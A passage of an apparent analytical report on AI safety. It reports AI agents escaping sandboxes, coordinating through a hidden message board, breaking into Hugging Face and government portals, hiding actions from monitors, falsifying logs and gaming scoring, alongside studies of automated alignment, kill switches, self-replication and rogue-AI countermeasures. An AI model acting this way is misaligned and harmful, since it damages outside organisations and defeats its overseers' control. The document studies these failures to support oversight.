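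Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, write a short paper about it and submit the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. Across all the runs they proposed 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues say roughly 150 were scored for each fault.

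The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these results, which is lower than the ordinary average when the results are uneven. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A method that brings no improvement on one of the tests scores zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

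The agents never saw the test questions, and each fault had one more test they didn't know about. The leading method improved on the original model in all ten of these hidden tests. Chen and colleagues then had another AI model invent new situations to provoke the fault, in conversations of up to five turns, and the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost all of them. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

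This is good evidence against the view that correcting visible faults generally just hides them. The agents worked towards a score, as the executive's developers did, but the models also improved where the agents had no score to work towards. Using several tests seems to have mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one test.

The hidden tests were fairly close to the visible ones, though. Chen and colleagues required each hidden test to use new situations but involve the same underlying mechanism. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, count as different mechanisms, and the researchers didn't test whether correcting one would also correct the other. They also didn't test whether the corrections would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

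The check for side effects was also rough. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 questions, so drops of this size were within the margin of error and the methods passed.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, since only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Picking the highest of 150 scores also makes the winner look better than it is, because some of its success will be luck.

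In a further experiment, a somewhat weaker model helped align a stronger one, as in the proposed chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The model trained with the best approach scored 65 percent on tests for the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent.

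A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

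### Faults that nobody has learned to measure

All ten faults had names, published tests and research the agents could read. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have none of these, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. For such a fault, the agents would have no score to improve, even if it became dangerous in a more capable model. Other faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have, and turning a few examples of any new fault into a test as soon as somebody finds them.

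In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute had already argued that this is the harder part of the problem. They examine the plan for a chain of successors, assuming that the AI agents are not trying to sabotage the research. They worry that the research could still lead to a convincing but wrong conclusion that the next system is safe.

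The argument is that researchers cannot rehearse a critical try, so they must study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Experts may disagree about such judgements, and people make systematic mistakes in them. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, and the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.

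Bowkis and colleagues think AI research will also contain mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might reveal the purpose of a test by putting the word "scheming" in the name of a file that the tested model can read. Reviewers might not think to check for that. There may also be far more research than people have time to read, and some of it may rely on ideas they cannot follow.

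Even if each result is correct, reviewers can also become overconfident by combining the results as if the studies were independent. Suppose they initially think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and the reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong and the studies therefore provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

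Scientists make errors of judgement too, and later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because they might discover their error from a dangerous system they have already released.

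This argument is strongest when applied to a critical try. With today's models, people usually discover mistakes about safety while they can still correct them, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They also don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in automated research. They cite cases such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 percent of attempts, but somebody caught those errors. One of their proposals is to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many the reviewers find.

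Chen and colleagues don't dispute the argument, and they cite it as a reason for choosing faults with existing tests. Their results show that agents can correct a fault once people know how to measure it. The results provide much less evidence about whether agents, or anyone else, would notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to find such faults before release. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimated how common each kind would be after release. Because the prompts came from real users, the new model identified the conversation as a test about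 as rarely as it did in actual use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Williams and colleagues concluded in retrospect that the audit would have found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before the model was released. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. In direct comparisons with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent.

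It predicted exact rates less well. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and there were 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce.

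The method can reveal a fault that nobody had named, as long as the fault appears in conversations like those people have already had and the audit flags it as misbehaviour. A fault that appears only when a model has a real opportunity to escape human control would probably not show up, because ordinary ChatGPT conversations contain no such opportunity.

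## AI failures in testing and use: detection, repair and recurrence

Real use exposes faults that tests miss, and OpenAI has built its safety policy on this. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do any mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it, by treating weak systems more cautiously than seems necessary. OpenAI did this when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

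OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It expects that some future systems may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post inclined OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He worried that OpenAI would stop a trial only if harm was almost guaranteed, which is the reverse of Wildavsky's worry.

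Iterative deployment depends on failures appearing while they are still small and on repairs lasting. OpenAI has published enough about its own failures since 2025 to check both conditions.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Many users complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

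A new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users were pleased. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions. Afterwards it began adding such tests and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if the measurements looked good.

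The conditions for correcting the fault were about as favourable as they get in AI. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the fault reached many users immediately. OpenAI ran the model on its own machines and had a better version ready to replace it. But it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Flattery also persists in language models generally, since it was one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers in 2026.

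A later, smaller case also went well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI published the post on 20 July 2026, the day its security staff began to suspect that its agents had attacked another firm.

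### The break-in at Hugging Face

That firm was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer accompanying technical report trace the failure back to May.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, but OpenAI had blocked internet access. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until agents that were supposed to work alone were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet with help from the notes.

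OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

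Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent also copied some private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data. OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main revelations. It found out on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and only because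 agents had also attacked its own network and set off an alarm there. Staff who followed up the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

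In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some could not be solved at all. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting anything, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how the data was obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

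Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and some earned high rewards for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received credit for solving the task. Some agents read the board, wrote that the attack was unethical and left. One hesitated because nobody had authorised the attack, but carried on after another posted "GO".

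The harm came from a test that OpenAI ran to find out how dangerous its models were. Like Castle Bravo, the test was supposed to be safe, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which made the test more dangerous than ordinary use. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

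OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

### Failures that took months to find

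Other cases took longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.

American government sites were affected in the same summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that agents found digital keys to data at the US Department of Education but retrieved only public information. In another incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into one of the Education Department's sites and failed. OpenAI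 had not confirmed this.

OpenAI learned of many such incidents by searching old records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) describes a review of roughly 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI had said the review could take months. The company still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found.

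Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published software that ran on 15 systems. Meta also said its models hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder (*After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

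### Two pauses in three months

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks that let them execute code. On 18 August it said it had also paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it restarted the largest run on 28 August.

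In response, OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly and required monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. It began rewarding agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and started building training exercises to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. For the most serious alarms, it required staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

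On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true and the alarm was among the most serious, staff took about four times as long as the new rule allowed.

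OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls it the company's second such pause in three months. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as new problems appeared.

OpenAI used an 11-day pause in frontier model training to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired those flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This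 assurance is limited because a more difficult route could still exist, and the agents at Hugging Face had combined several difficult steps.

METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile tested OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

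The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The loop worked in this case, because OpenAI found the fault and acted on it before release. But the newer model still had a tendency that OpenAI had been trying to correct since July.

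By November OpenAI could intervene faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of the decision to do so. A monitoring model can order the stop without waiting for a person. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. The system would have helped on 20 September, when by California's account the delay came after detection, but not in July, when nobody knew there was anything to stop.

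Anthropic paused without a new incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for the company's next flagship model. He said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, would wait longer if not satisfied by January, and would continue smaller research runs in the meantime. In the older debate's terms, this is anticipation, whereas OpenAI's pauses responded to earlier trouble.

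### How much time there is to learn

A company can use what it learns from one version in the next only if it learns in time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. It planned a shorter gap in 2026. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's release began on 3 September and that OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, four to eight weeks later.

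The flattery took about three days to discover, so a ten-week gap before the next version left plenty of time to change it. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn of the Medicare access. If a developer releases a version every five weeks and needs ten weeks to discover a failure, two more versions will come out before it starts on a repair. Because training starts well before release, a third may already be in training.

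Something like this happened before the Hugging Face attack. The research model behind most of the attack was trained in May and June, while agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. OpenAI did not recognise the importance of the failure in time, and some of the training rewards reinforced similar behaviour. Training can therefore reinforce a failure before developers notice it.

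OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, which was long enough to find and repair flaws in its own systems. But it expected its review of past activity to take months, so it resumed training before it knew everything its earlier agents had done. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year after its second crash, even though Boeing had a much better idea of what was wrong than OpenAI did.

Releases also continued. Reports in November suggested a delay to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Inc. Russia (2026), and OpenAI did not link any delay to the incidents. By early December, OpenAI was offering Astra and Sol 6.2 models to users of a coding tool owned by SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

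### Whether the loop is working

| Case | What failed | Who noticed, and when | Repair and lasting damage | Similar failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered users and encouraged bad decisions | Users and OpenAI, within about three days | OpenAI restored the old version but could not undo what users had done on its advice | Flattery remains a common fault in language models |
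| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Claude models breached three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | One model's software had already run on 15 systems | Three organisations breached before the disclosure |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's agents gained access to a government portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the government in September; lasting damage unclear | Agents also reached US government data that summer |
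| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI after nine days | The companies replaced credentials, but agents had already copied private data | An agent escaped again on 20 September |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | An agent reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI's monitor, reportedly within minutes | OpenAI contained the incident and tightened its restrictions | OpenAI's test agents found further escape routes |

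Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that everyone survived these failures and that OpenAI got better at noticing them. When agents first reached the internet without permission in May, OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand how serious this was, but in September it took minutes. The September incident was also much smaller, with one agent contacting a chatbot instead of hundreds attacking a company. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and responded appropriately by stopping some of its work, publishing an account and changing its methods. Morone and Woodhouse found a similar pattern in the regulation of toxic chemicals.

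The first argument against is that the repairs held only briefly. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart after the July repair, and it took them just over three weeks after the August repairs. Each time, OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, and an agent found another. No exploited flaw recurred, but agents repeatedly broke out of their limits. The repeated breakouts matter more for safety, because a capable agent can look for a new flaw whenever someone repairs an old one.

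Both accounts are right about different parts of the loop. OpenAI improved its detection a great deal and its response somewhat, but there is little evidence that it removed the behaviour, and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it did not. OpenAI's new training on impossible tasks is an attempt to correct the cause instead of the symptoms, as Wentworth advises. A fair test of that training would be to give later models an impossible task with an unguarded way out and count how often they take it.

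Until the behaviour changes, safety depends mostly on developers detecting it in time, and there are reasons to doubt that they always will. Agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not to hide from their developers, but the same skill would work for both. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

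### Incidents missing from the record

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such failures there have been. California's complaint says the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the larger number exceeds what outside researchers had discovered. The 80 cases include losses of control much smaller than a successful attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

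If none of about 80 such incidents was irrecoverable for humanity, the rule of three puts the share that would be at less than about 4 percent. That limit is not very reassuring, because at a share of 4 percent, another 80 incidents would have about a 95 percent chance of including an irrecoverable one. The share for today's models is probably far lower, since none of them seems close to being able to take over, but this judgement is based on the models' abilities, not on the count. The count is even weaker evidence about stronger models. It also could not include an irrecoverable failure, because nobody would be left to record one, and the same problem applies to using the survival of the species as evidence.

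The record of a single incident can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not cover the earlier failures in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. To analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. Their data was also missing some of the activity of the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

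METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigations. OpenAI has since given the research groups METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to its internal systems under a pilot programme. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material.

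Two independent searches would help to estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose a company finds 80 incidents and outside researchers, searching separately, find 20. If 16 of those 20 are already on the company's list, the company's search seems to catch about 80 percent of incidents, so there are probably about 100 in total. The method requires comparing everything each group found. It also assumes that incidents one group misses are no harder for the other to find. That would be false if agents had concealed what they did, because both groups would tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total could be much higher than the estimate.

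## Reversing a loss of control, and keeping failures small enough to reverse

Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that President Trump has said we "always have something to stop" AI systems. Some members of Congress want the law to guarantee that people can stop these systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes several bills from the summer and autumn of 2026, including one that would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

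A switch of this kind works while the system runs on machines its developer controls, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere or undo what an agent has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that if the agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the payment may still go through. Since 2025, several studies have examined what people could do about a system that had spread beyond its developer's control.

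### Fighting a rogue AI everywhere at once

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an AI system that had spread around the world or soon would, could survive without human maintainers, and posed an imminent, large-scale threat to people.

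One measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to try it. The attack would probably badly damage the power grids that people would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

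Shutting down the Internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete, because the network has almost no central points of failure. The most practical target might be the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If they were shut down, most look-ups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Closing the busiest exchange points and undersea cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without the Internet.

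The last measure is to send other AI programs after the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thought this somewhat more promising, since the defenders could give their programs whole data centres while the rogue system had to search for machines to run on. But programs under strict limits might lose, and giving them enough independence to win might make them hard to control too.

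Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has already spread, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The study is preliminary, and it excludes local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer preferred wherever people know the targets. It is good evidence against relying on a last-minute global remedy, but weaker evidence about a system that people catch early.

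### Pulling the plug on one data centre

Even the local measures are harder than they sound. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent, which is not a superintelligence, breaks into a few hundred organisations, extracts payments and gives the firm false records of what it is doing. The paper sets out six responses, in the order people would try them.

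| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
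| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

If each of the first five of the six barriers failed independently one time in five, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several failures on purpose, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or tampering with the equipment that would carry it out. Cutting grid power may also fail to shut down a data centre, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that disconnected them. And if an agent can move to new machines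 faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

Officials would first have to agree that they faced an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments relied mostly on developers to detect a loss of control, with little outside checking. Containment might fail if a system acquired substantial resources before anyone noticed, so late detection could make a recoverable failure irrecoverable. The report recommended shared definitions, regular exercises, whistleblower protection and possibly mandatory incident reporting.

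Exercises have exposed similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two from 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. In both, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing the president's security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because that would shape how other countries reacted.

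### Making recovery possible in advance

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides losses of control into those that are extremely costly to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse. For the first kind, he recommends different responses depending on whether the system is resisting. If it isn't, and the problem is that automated systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets may be enough. If the system is resisting, he recommends escalating in planned steps, from isolating particular machines up to shutting down power plants. People would also have to remove the system before restoring anything, because it might have left dormant copies that would start up again.

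No response plan helps if recovery is impossible, but preparation might make recovery possible, though costly, in some of those cases. Engineers could fit power plants with a physical shutdown that only people can operate, or build robots that cannot act without cryptographic authorisation from people. Stocks of food and medicine would also help, since officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can survive it. In the earlier arithmetic, these measures lower q, the share of failures that are irrecoverable, without making failures rarer.

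The approach has another advantage, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*. Defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would work just as well against an obedient one controlled by a criminal or a hostile government. But nobody can test such defences against a superintelligence beforehand, so judging whether they are strong enough also depends on whether test results from weaker systems transfer.

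### Whether an AI system could copy itself

All these plans become harder to carry out if the system can copy itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills this requires with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers in its network), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

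AISI adds that the models would probably fail under real-world conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* explains that this is partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence at that time of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. Since then, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has shown several models completing the whole process on vulnerable computers in an experiment, though none did so every time.

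A high score on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing all of them in a row. If replication took four steps and a model managed each with probability 0.6, it would complete the sequence about 13 percent of the time. But repeated tries can help an AI system as well as its designers. If the model made 20 independent attempts and nobody noticed, it would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so defenders have to catch the failed attempts.

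### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ways to correct the model. Users can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off any monitoring, and AISI notes that the developer cannot patch weaknesses it discovers later. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them deleted it, ten people would still have copies and could make more.

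This makes publication irreversible, but a failure may still be recoverable if the model can do only limited harm. Published weights also help people find faults. Because the weights were available, Heidari and colleagues could examine the internal signs of test awareness, and Chen and colleagues could retrain models to remove known faults. The case for publishing weakens as models become more dangerous, because a mistake can do more harm while the benefit to research stays the same.

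Keeping weights private only postpones the problem, because a given capability gets cheaper to develop over time and other developers will eventually match it. AISI describes the delay as a buffer in which society can prepare. For example, a company that withholds a model good at finding software flaws gives others time to repair their software using similar tools.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

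People could also lose control without any system escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes also reinforce one another. For instance, a company that earns most of its money without employees can use that money to lobby for rules that suit it.

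Each step in handing decisions to AI may be easy to reverse at first and hard to reverse later. A tax office that replaces fifty examiners with an AI system could hire them back the next year. Twenty years later, the examiners have retired, the system has made the rules too complicated for people to apply, and a dozen other agencies rely on its output. The office could return to human examiners only if the other agencies changed too, and they are in the same position. A company that went back to slower human decisions would lose business to competitors that kept using AI.

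Gruetzemacher classes this as an accidental loss of control, for which he proposes circuit breakers. They seem a poor fit here, because there is no moment at which one should trip. Growing dependence also makes every kill switch more disruptive to use. A security specialist interviewed by ITPro warned that work processes could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable, which is already true of ordinary business software.

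The argument is a prediction from incentives, and no society has yet lost control in this way. People could still use their votes and property to slow the process, and they would have far more time to notice it than in a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these powers would last, since states have respected them partly because they needed their citizens' cooperation. Their concern is a reason for institutions to keep enough trained people and working alternatives to be able to go back, and to test this occasionally by doing so.

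### Systems that accept correction

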